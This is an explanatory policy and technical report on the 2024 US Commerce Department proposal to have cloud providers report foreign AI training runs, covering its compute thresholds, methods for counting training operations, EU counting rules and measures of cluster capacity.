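# Using computing power to identify AI training runs that could enable malicious cyber activity

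## The proposal to report large training runs

In January 2024 the United States Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal and the presidential order behind it relied on computing power as the sign of a potentially dangerous model, because a cloud company can in principle see how much computing a customer uses, while a model can't be tested before it exists. There is no known final version of the rule, but any rule of this kind raises the same technical problem of how to identify a risky training run by its size.

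### Training runs, operations and clusters

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets these weights. The developer's software gives the model a piece of data, measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one instance of this process. The Department of Commerce's proposed regulation (2024) defined the term very broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covers both pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and even a few hours of fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task. It doesn't cover inference, which means running a finished model to get answers from it.

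Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. Each is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base ten, for example, 0.00045 would be 45 × 10^-5, though computers normally use base two. One arithmetic step on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, while speed is the number performed per second, written FLOP/s. The thresholds below use both measures.

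The largest training runs need far more arithmetic than one chip can supply. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 of them. Developers therefore use clusters, in which a fast network connects many chips to work on a single job. A hundred thousand chips of that speed have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second.

A developer who does not own a computing cluster can rent one from a cloud provider, which US regulators call an Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) provider. Customers choose and run their own software on machines that the provider maintains. The proposed regulation covers free trials, virtual machines that share one physical computer, and "bare-metal" servers reserved for a single customer. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce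 Department office that issued the proposal, wrote that it would also cover proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. The rule would therefore reach beyond the few firms with giant AI clusters. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although BIS acknowledged that most of them probably do not sell IaaS products.

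### Why officials worried about rented machines

Concern about the misuse of rented American computers predates concern about AI-assisted hacking. In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during such an emergency. The later measures described in this section, including the proposal to report large training runs, are based on that declaration.

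On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, called foreign abuse of rented US infrastructure a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" (*Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, 2021). According to the order, foreign attackers rent American servers, work from them, then move to replacement machines and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records through legal process. Resellers make this easier. A foreign company can rent capacity from a US provider and rent it out to others, and if it doesn't keep records of its customers, a court order served on the US provider turns up only the reseller's name.

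Trump's order, which does not mention AI, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and keep records on them. The Secretary would also gain the power to restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for whole countries with a record of abuse.

The 180 days ran out in July 2021. In September the Department published an advance notice asking for views and received 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed the point supported verifying customers, though some said capable attackers would get around an identity check. The Department published a proposed rule more than two years later, and by then the rule had a second purpose.

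That purpose came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which covered AI in general. Section 4.2(c) continued earlier policy on rented servers, and in a letter to Congress the same day, Biden tied its reporting duties to the 2015 emergency and to Trump's order. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any deal in which a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model that might be able to help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to give the same information to their American supplier. BIS published the proposal on 29 January 2024, 91 days after Biden's order, and included Trump's customer identification scheme in it.

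BIS justified the two halves of that proposal differently. In its opening pages, it stated as fact that foreign attackers had used rented US servers for theft and espionage. It wrote only that attackers "could use" large-scale rented computing to train AI models that assist or automate their work, and that this possibility had "raised considerable concern". The concern is reasonable, but the case for the older measure supports the new one less well than the joint proposal suggests. An intruder who wants a server for a week needs very little computing and a false name. A customer training one of the largest models in the world rents tens of thousands of chips and could hardly do so unnoticed with a stolen credit card. The provider will know that such a customer exists, but it may not know who is behind the account (particularly if a reseller sits in between) or what the machines are doing.

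### The interim condition

Someone had to decide which models count as having "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Biden left that to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to determine a set of technical conditions and revise them as necessary. Until then, section 4.2(c)(iii) supplied a stopgap. A model fell into the class if it met all of the following:

- It requires more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This is a total, not a speed. Counting integer operations, which use whole numbers, closes off an easy escape for a developer whose hardware can train in whole-number arithmetic.
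- It trains on a cluster that has a set of machines physically located together in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second) connects those machines "transitively". If machine A has a link to B and B has a link to C, then A and C count as connected even without a cable between them.
- The cluster has a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. This is the peak on paper, whatever speed the job really reaches.

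The drafting is loose in places. The capacity clause has no "at least" or "more than" before 10^20, so a hyper-literal reading would exclude faster clusters, which nobody can have intended. The network clause covers speeds "over" 100 Gbit/s, so a cluster wired at exactly that speed would seem to fall outside it. The verb "requires" is also imprecise, because the test elsewhere in the same order is how much computing a developer used to train the model, which could be more than the model requires if the developer was wasteful.

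The word "and" matters much more, because it joins the count of operations to the description of the cluster, so a run must meet every condition to be covered. A run far above the operation threshold is not covered if its cluster is too small or too spread out. The smallest covered run on the smallest covered cluster would take 10^26 operations divided by 10^20 operations per second, which is 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at theoretical peak. The four hypothetical cases below assume links faster than 100 Gbit/s within each site.

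| Training run | Total operations | Peak capacity (operations per second) | Shortest possible duration | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run on a large cluster | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^20 at one site | 12 days | Yes |
| Same run on a slower cluster | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^19 at one site | 46 days | No |
| Same run split between two data centres | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^19 at each site | 19 days | No |
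| Fine-tuning on a large cluster | 10^24 | 2 × 10^20 at one site | 83 minutes | No |

The first three rows could produce exactly the same model. Only one of them would lead to a report.

A customer can stay out of the class by using a smaller cluster and waiting roughly two extra months. Real jobs run below theoretical peak, which pushes developers towards bigger machines, but a slower cluster can still finish a large job. Suppose a job achieves 40 per cent of peak and the customer is willing to wait 90 days. A cluster with a peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the capacity in the condition, then completes 10^26 operations in time. On a cluster that just meets the condition, the same job takes 29 days. A customer who wanted to avoid a report could accept the delay, and another might accept it without having heard of the rule, because smaller clusters were what the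 provider had free.

Requiring both conditions still has an advantage. A provider knows what machines it owns and how it has wired them, but it has to estimate the number of operations in a customer's job. If it looks only at tenants of very large clusters, it has to make that estimate for only a few accounts. The drawback is that the combined condition identifies only large runs in large single-site clusters, not all large runs.

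Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order set interim limits for a separate reporting duty on companies that develop models or own clusters. It uses the same two figures as the cyber provision in section 4.2(c), but meeting either one is enough: any model above 10^26 operations triggers a report, and so does any cluster with the stated networking and capacity. The order could have used the same approach in the cyber provision, which instead requires both. A developer's own run above 10^26 operations on scattered small clusters would therefore meet the limits in section 4.2(b), but the same run by a foreign customer on rented machines would not meet the condition in section 4.2(c). The cyber provision also has no lower limit for any special kind of data, such as computer code, whereas section 4.2(b) sets one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

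The interim condition also never bound a cloud provider. Biden had directed the Secretary to propose regulations, and providers would have to report only once those regulations were final.

### What the proposed rule would have covered

The proposed rule covered large AI models that might be useful in cyberattacks. It defined this class in two steps, without repeating the 10^26 figure, and the problem is how the two steps fit together.

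Under the first step, a model belongs to the class if it has "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and has capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". The phrase "dual-use foundation model" comes from Biden's order, which defines it as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets this definition even if safeguards stop ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

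The Department of Commerce then listed examples of the malicious activity it had in mind:

- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information
- vulnerability discovery, the search for exploitable flaws in software
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding
- data poisoning, the corruption of data on which other systems depend
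- selecting and prioritising targets
- generating or spreading disinformation or misinformation
- remote command-and-control of cyber operations

Disinformation is the one item on the list that does not fit the same regulation's definition of malicious cyber-enabled activities, which covers those that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Writing a false news story does none of this. With disinformation and social engineering on the list, it is also hard to name a competent language model that the list would exclude, since any system that can write a fluent email can write a deceptive one. The law firm Morrison Foerster reached the same conclusion in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warning that without narrow technical limits, the definition could cover any sufficiently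 large model.

The technical conditions in the definition's other step therefore have to determine which models belong to the class. A model "shall be considered" to belong if it meets conditions that the Department sets out in interpretive rules. An interpretive rule is an agency's published reading of its own regulation, and US agencies can generally issue one without first seeking public comment. BIS wanted to be able to act quickly because the technology was moving fast. It did not say what the conditions would be, and its only example was that they "may include the compute used to pre-train the model" exceeding a specified level.

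The proposed rule is circular. It covers models that could help an attacker, and a provider identifies those models by whether they pass the computing threshold. The Secretary sets that threshold by working out from the definition which models could help an attacker. None of these steps requires anyone to measure what a model can do.

This circularity is tolerable if independent evidence links computing power to skill at cyberattacks. The proposed text leaves that evidence to the later rules. Without it, a threshold produces both false positives and false negatives. The interim condition would have covered a gigantic weather model that could not write code, because the condition does not depend on what a model learns. It would have missed a much smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws, although that model is a better example of what the officials feared.

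A test based only on a model's capabilities would not have worked for this purpose either. BIS wanted a report when the customer rents the machines or trains on them, and at that point there is often no finished model to examine. The provider also has no general right to examine the customer's model, but it can see how much computing power the customer is using before the model is finished. That is a good reason to use computing power as a trigger for closer attention, but a weaker reason to write, as BIS did, that the technical conditions would be a "binding interpretation" of which models have the capabilities in question.

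The definition is also ambiguous for anyone who would have had to comply. Its last sentence makes the technical conditions sufficient for inclusion in the class, but not necessary. Read strictly, the definition could still cover a model below every published threshold if it had "technical parameters of concern" and the right capabilities, and the provider would have to judge that for itself. BIS probably meant to include only models that meet the published conditions, but the proposed text does not make this explicit.

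### What happened to the proposal

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepted the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements and others wanted it to narrow the range of products and providers it covered. One argument was that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud providers. Akin Gump still expected a final rule.

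No final rule had appeared by the end of 2024. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (Export Compliance Daily, 30 December 2024) still listed the rule among the items on the bureau's agenda.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later, in an order reprinted in the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. A copy of the proposed regulation collected that March for AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, was still listed as a proposal.

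Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, was not revoked. In March 2026 he continued the cyber emergency for another year, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the order among the measures taken under that emergency and records a revocation only for Biden's order. The customer identification part of the proposal therefore still has a presidential order behind it, but the part on training runs came from an instruction in Biden's order and would probably need a new instruction.

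Later US measures use other criteria. An executive order of June 2026 uses a model's tested cyber capability. A remote-access rule of November 2026 uses the computing capacity a data centre provides, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

As of December 2026, there is no known record that the Commerce Department finalised or formally withdrew the 2024 proposal. A final rule would have to appear in the Federal Register, so it is very unlikely that one exists. A withdrawal is harder to rule out, because an agency can drop a proposal with little more than a line in its regulatory agenda. If the Department revived the text unchanged, its definition would refer to interpretive rules that nobody is known to have written. The fallback figure of 10^26 operations lapsed when Trump revoked the order that contained it.

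## Counting the operations in a training run

A threshold such as 10^26 operations is useful only if someone can work out how many operations a run takes. There are two standard ways to do this. A developer can multiply the size of the model by the amount of training data. Someone who knows only the hardware can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The Department of Commerce wanted cloud providers to include an estimated number of operations in every report, but it proposed no method for estimating it. A provider normally knows only the hardware, and a hardware estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

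### Counting from the model

For most language models, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. If the model reads the same text ten times during training, each token in it counts ten times.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic that the computer does for each token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which most of the work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Each number that comes out of a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers that went in:

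y = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by one input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. This step is called the forward pass, and it is the only one needed to use a finished model.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the software traces the error in the model's prediction back through the layers. It makes two calculations in each layer:

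- It works out how much each input to the layer contributed to the error, so that it can do the same for the layer before. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.
- It works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adds the answer to a total for that weight. This again takes one multiplication and one addition.

The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight and the forward pass takes two, for a total of six. The software also updates the weights, but only once per large batch of tokens, so the extra arithmetic is small enough to ignore.

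The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which tell developers how to count operations under the EU's AI Act. In one example, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

Many of the largest models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through a few blocks of weights and skips the rest. Skipped weights do no arithmetic, so the formula should include only the active parameters. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a consultation draft from the European Commission's AI Office, defined parameters this way. The final guidelines count all the model's parameters but limit the formula to "some dense" language models, which use all their weights for every token.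 For other designs, the developer has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Applying the final formula to a mixture-of-experts model can overstate the operations many times over.

The formula also leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage. The comparisons themselves involve no weights, and their cost grows with the length of the passage. A typical transformer with L layers, each d numbers wide, has about 12 × L × d² weights, so its forward pass takes about 24 × L × d² operations per token. On a passage of n tokens, the comparisons add about 2 × L × n × d. Dividing the extra operations by the ones in the formula gives the relative size of the omission:

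n / (12 × d)

For a model 8,000 numbers wide trained on passages of 4,000 tokens, the formula omits about 4 per cent of the operations. For the same model trained on passages of 96,000 tokens, it omits half.

The Commission seems to have made a mistake. It treats a dense model as large enough for the formula if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. The 2020 paper it cites, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width instead of the number of parameters, as does the calculation above. Any model with a billion parameters passes the Commission's test at any realistic passage length, even when the formula gives only half the true count. The difference hardly matters for pre-training on short passages, but it matters more for later training on long chains of reasoning.

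### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. If the number of chips changes during the run, the estimator applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

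A cloud provider has good records of how many chips a customer uses and for how many seconds. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that providers already collect chip-hours and chip types for commercial purposes such as billing. The other two inputs are harder to determine.

A provider's monitoring software may show that a chip is busy 100 per cent of the time even if its utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it reaches, is a third. The developer can calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second, but the provider usually has to assume a figure. The Commission assumed 50 per cent in its examples.

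A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Software can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and a chip processes shorter numbers faster. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The customer chooses the format, and the provider may not know which. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts as one, whatever the format, and the interim condition in Biden's order made no distinction either. Total processing performance, the export-control measure of chip capacity, does adjust for the length of the numbers. For runs that mix formats, the AI Office told developers in its draft to average the formats' peak speeds, but the Commission's final instructions include averaging only across different types of chip.

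Direct measurement could replace some of this guesswork. According to Ansari, the H100 already contains counters that track floating-point operations. However, engineers designed them for debugging, not to prevent customers from falsifying the readings.

A provider doesn't have to guess if it needs only an upper bound on the size of a training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, points out that no single job can use more computing than the customer's total. If the provider also assumes full utilisation at the chip's fastest training format, its figure is very unlikely to be too low. The provider doesn't need to ask any further questions if a customer's upper bound is under the threshold. However, the bound covers only that provider's machines, so a customer who splits a run between two companies could pass the threshold without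 either of them knowing.

### One run counted both ways

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published the inputs for both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speeds in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats. In its December 2024 technical report, the company said pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.66 million chip-hours in total. That is consistent with the 2,048-chip cluster it described, which would need 54 days.

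The model method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

For the hardware method, 2.66 million chip-hours is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. In that time, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak or 1.9 × 10^25 at their 8-bit peak, so the model count implies a utilisation of about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Neither percentage is a pure measure of efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and kept the more sensitive steps in longer formats.

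A provider who knew only the chip-hours would have to assume a utilisation rate, and 40 per cent is a reasonable guess for a well-run job. The table compares the results.

| Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | Operations | Multiple of the model count |
|---|---|---|
| From the model, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| From the hardware, 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.15 |
| From the hardware, 40% of 8-bit peak | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
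| Hardware ceiling, 100% of 8-bit peak | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.8 |
| From the model, total parameters by mistake | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 |

Knowing the number format can make a provider's estimate worse. A provider who wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers would overestimate the operation count by 15 per cent. If the provider learned that the customer was using 8-bit numbers but still assumed 40 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 131 per cent too high, because that utilisation is normal for 16-bit work but unrealistic for 8-bit work.

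This error would not push this run over a threshold of 10^26 operations, since even the ceiling is less than a fifth of that. For a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, though, the same error would produce an estimate of about 1.2 × 10^26 and lead to an unnecessary report.

All of these figures come from DeepSeek, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that they are right. A cloud provider could do a better check, because it has its own record of the chip-hours to compare with the parameters and tokens the customer declares. This would take little effort, and few other checks exist. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported computing figures without an independent technical means of verifying them. If DeepSeek had rented its chips and declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, the implied utilisation would have dropped to about 12 per cent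 of the 16-bit peak, which is low enough to justify asking the customer about it. The check would probably miss a smaller understatement, since utilisation varies a good deal between accurately declared jobs.

### Which stages of training count

The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 covers only pre-training. Whether the later stages count toward the total depends on the rule. The American proposal's definition of a training run covers every stage, but the only technical condition that the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) suggested was based on pre-training.

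A threshold based on pre-training alone could exclude large training runs and include small ones. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. A customer could take a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, use another 2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning and remain below it. Another customer might spend an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model that somebody else had pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Read literally, the rule would require the provider to report the fine-tuning, because it is a training run and the model is above the threshold. To recognise that case, the provider would need to know which model the customer had loaded.

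How much the gap matters depends on how much computing developers use after pre-training. DeepSeek reported that post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, or 0.2 per cent. In April 2025 the AI Office wrote that pre-training made up the "vast majority" of the total for the most advanced models. Three months later, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that post-training a later model, V3.2, took more than 10 per cent as much computing as pre-training it. These figures vary too widely to give a typical share, and there is no known public breakdown for the leading models of 2026. But they show that a regulator can no longer assume that post-training is negligible.

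Reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Producing an attempt takes only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter for each token. Learning from it takes the usual six. The total is roughly:

operations ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

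If the developer trains on a quarter of what the model generates, each token used for training requires 14 operations per parameter, eight to generate four tokens and six to learn from one. Counting only the learning step omits more than half of these operations. With the hardware method, a provider who assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout will probably count too many operations, because chips that generate text one token at a time often run well below the utilisation of pre-training.

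Generating attempts is physically the same activity as running a finished model for users, but the existing thresholds don't cover ordinary use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK regimes and found that none attached a duty to inference. A forward pass counts as part of training only if the developer later trains on the output.

### The European rules for the total

The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them, and the computing criterion was still in use in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The guidelines count operations differently for two thresholds. The threshold of 10^23 operations helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and its total includes only computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights. Above the threshold of 10^25, the AI Act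 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and places heavier duties on its developer. For this threshold, the developer should add up all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The computing used to generate training data therefore counts towards the higher line. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computing behind all 100 goes into the total, because the developer needed the full set to find the ten. The guidelines don't mention attempts in reinforcement learning by name, but the same reasoning would include them. Developers generate a lot of data that never reaches a final training set, so the link between this computing and the finished model can be loose. But excluding discarded samples would let a developer leave out most of the computing used in a very selective process.

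Publicly accessible data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This leaves a small loophole, because a developer could publish its generated data before training on it. That would also give the data to its competitors, which probably makes the loophole unattractive.

The Commission also lets developers leave out:

- model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
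- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data whose results the developer discards
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- the training of a teacher model, whose outputs a developer uses to train another model
- recalculation of intermediate results to save memory

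The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore discard some of them and recalculate them when needed. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass and raises the count from six operations per weight to eight. A chip's operation counter would include this extra third, which the European total leaves out.

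### Teachers, abandoned runs and borrowed weights

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader total that counts all the computation a developer uses on the way to the final system, including abandoned branches of training, recalculated results and the training of teacher models. They worry that a developer with a reason to report a low total will find ways to move work outside a narrow definition. They knew of only two earlier public sets of guidelines, the Commission's draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and thought both allowed this.

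Casper and colleagues' main example is the teacher model used in distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can pass on much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. They point out that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its more powerful model R1, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training. The count of 3.3 × 10^24 operations leaves it out too. They credited the Commission's draft with including teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training. The operations used to generate data with the teacher still count, unless the data is public.

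The two approaches also differ on how to treat existing weights. Under the European guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights, or merges several models into one, should include the computing that went into them. Casper and colleagues would exempt anything already openly available for free, because records of its origin are often poor and anyone can use it. They suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

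A hypothetical project shows how much these choices matter. A developer pre-trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 40 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on 10 trillion of them. The developer also recalculates every forward pass during pre-training, abandons one branch and trains a private teacher model. The figures below are in units of 10^25 operations, so a total above 10 exceeds a threshold of 10^26 operations.

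| Part of the project | Pre-training only | European cumulative total | Everything upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning step | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: generated attempts | – | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Recalculation during pre-training | – | – | 2.8 |
| Abandoned branch | – | – | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 5.0 |
| Total | 8.4 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

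The same project is below the threshold by one counting method, slightly above it by another, and at twice the threshold by the broadest. Excluding the generated attempts would lower the European total to 9.6, which would put the model below the threshold.

There is a good case for a rule about cyberattacks to include the operations used to train a teacher model in its student's total. A small model that has learned from a large one to find software flaws may be nearly as useful to an attacker, even though its own training used few operations. But the teacher's operations would then count towards every model that learned from it. If a developer had one large teacher and a hundred small students, all hundred students would be above the threshold, including some that only summarise emails. Casper and colleagues leave open how to treat families of closely related models, and suggest that regulators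 may prefer to regulate the developer or the whole family.

A cloud provider also can't calculate the broad total on its own, because a teacher model may have been trained in another company's data centre two years earlier. Casper and colleagues want developers to file an itemised account, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for each exemption. They would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rule doesn't discourage it. They would also add a separate threshold for money spent, because a developer can avoid a computing threshold by paying people to write training data, which uses almost no computing. An American rule could have cloud providers request such an account from customers, and each provider could check the part that ran on its own machines.

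Under a further Commission test, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. The test is a weak guide to cyber risk, because it wouldn't cover a modification of up to 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues warn that modest further development of a very capable model can change its abilities substantially.

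### Permitted error and timing

None of these totals will be exact. The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result to be accurate within 30 per cent of the reported figure. In the draft, the AI Office had presumed approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, and still be within the permitted error. The 30 per cent margin would allow the 15 per cent error in the DeepSeek example, but not the error from assuming 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

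Developers have to make the European estimate before the main pre-training run starts, since they must plan and reserve the computing in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant figures and explaining how they reached it. If it is below, they have to keep tracking the total during training and afterwards. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office asked for an advance estimate of pre-training only, because a developer might not yet know how much post-training it would do. The final guidelines cover the cumulative total, so before pre-training starts, developers now also have to forecast the computing they will use for reinforcement learning.

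Estimating in advance would be even harder for a cloud provider. It records chip-hours only as the job runs, and at the start it knows little more than the size and length of the reservation. The American proposal covered deals that "could result" in the training of a large model, so a provider would often have had to report before it had any measurements. It would have had to base the number in that first report on the reservation or the customer's own plan.

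## Measuring the capacity of a computing cluster

A rule based on a cluster's capacity doesn't require anyone to forecast how much computing a training run will use. When a customer signs a contract for 10,000 chips, the provider knows their type and how it has wired them, and can work out their combined peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Capacity also limits how much computing the customer can do. A cluster with a peak of 10^18 operations per second can perform at most about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, whatever software it runs.

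The drawback is that capacity says nothing about use: the same cluster can train a language model or run a finished chatbot.

Two American measures have set a threshold for cluster capacity. The interim condition in Biden's 2023 order applied only to runs that also passed 10^26 operations. An export rule that BIS issued in November 2026 set a capacity threshold roughly a hundredth of the order's.

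### The 2023 condition in chips and days

Biden's order set the capacity figure at 10^20 operations per second but did not specify the number format. The choice of format changes the size of the cluster needed to reach that figure by a factor of four. The table uses Nvidia's H100. The table's last column shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation.

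| Speed used to measure the H100 | Peak per chip (operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 | 116 |

All three clusters have the same theoretical capacity and could finish the job in 11.6 days at full speed. In practice, the smallest would need almost four months, while the largest could finish in one month.

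The sparsity figure assumes that two of every four weights are zero, so the chip can skip them. Nvidia advertises this speed, but developers rarely reach it in training. Since the order refers to capacity "for training AI", there is a good argument for ignoring the sparsity figure. The 8-bit speed is harder to exclude, because DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in that format. A provider with 60,000 H100s in one building would therefore have been above the limit on one reasonable reading of the order and below it on another.

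The ambiguity grows as number formats get shorter. Nvidia's B200, a later chip, also supports 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's researchers have used in experimental pre-training. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 44,000 of these chips at 16 bits but only about 11,000 at 4 bits. A limit in operations per second that didn't specify the number format would cover smaller clusters each time chipmakers added a shorter format, even if developers kept training with longer numbers.

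The requirement for networking above 100 Gbit/s excludes almost no additional clusters. Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server has a 400 Gbit/s network port for each chip, so practically any cluster built for large training runs would meet the requirement. Ordinary web servers might not, but no realistic number of them would reach 10^20 operations per second anyway.

### Total processing performance

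US export controls deal with the format problem by using total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 16 bits (989 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8), because it does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. If a chip's formats give different results, its TPP is the highest one. The definition excludes the speed-up from sparsity. A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum over its chips.

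The 2023 figure of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits or 800 million at 8 bits. An order written in TPP would have needed only one threshold for both bit lengths.

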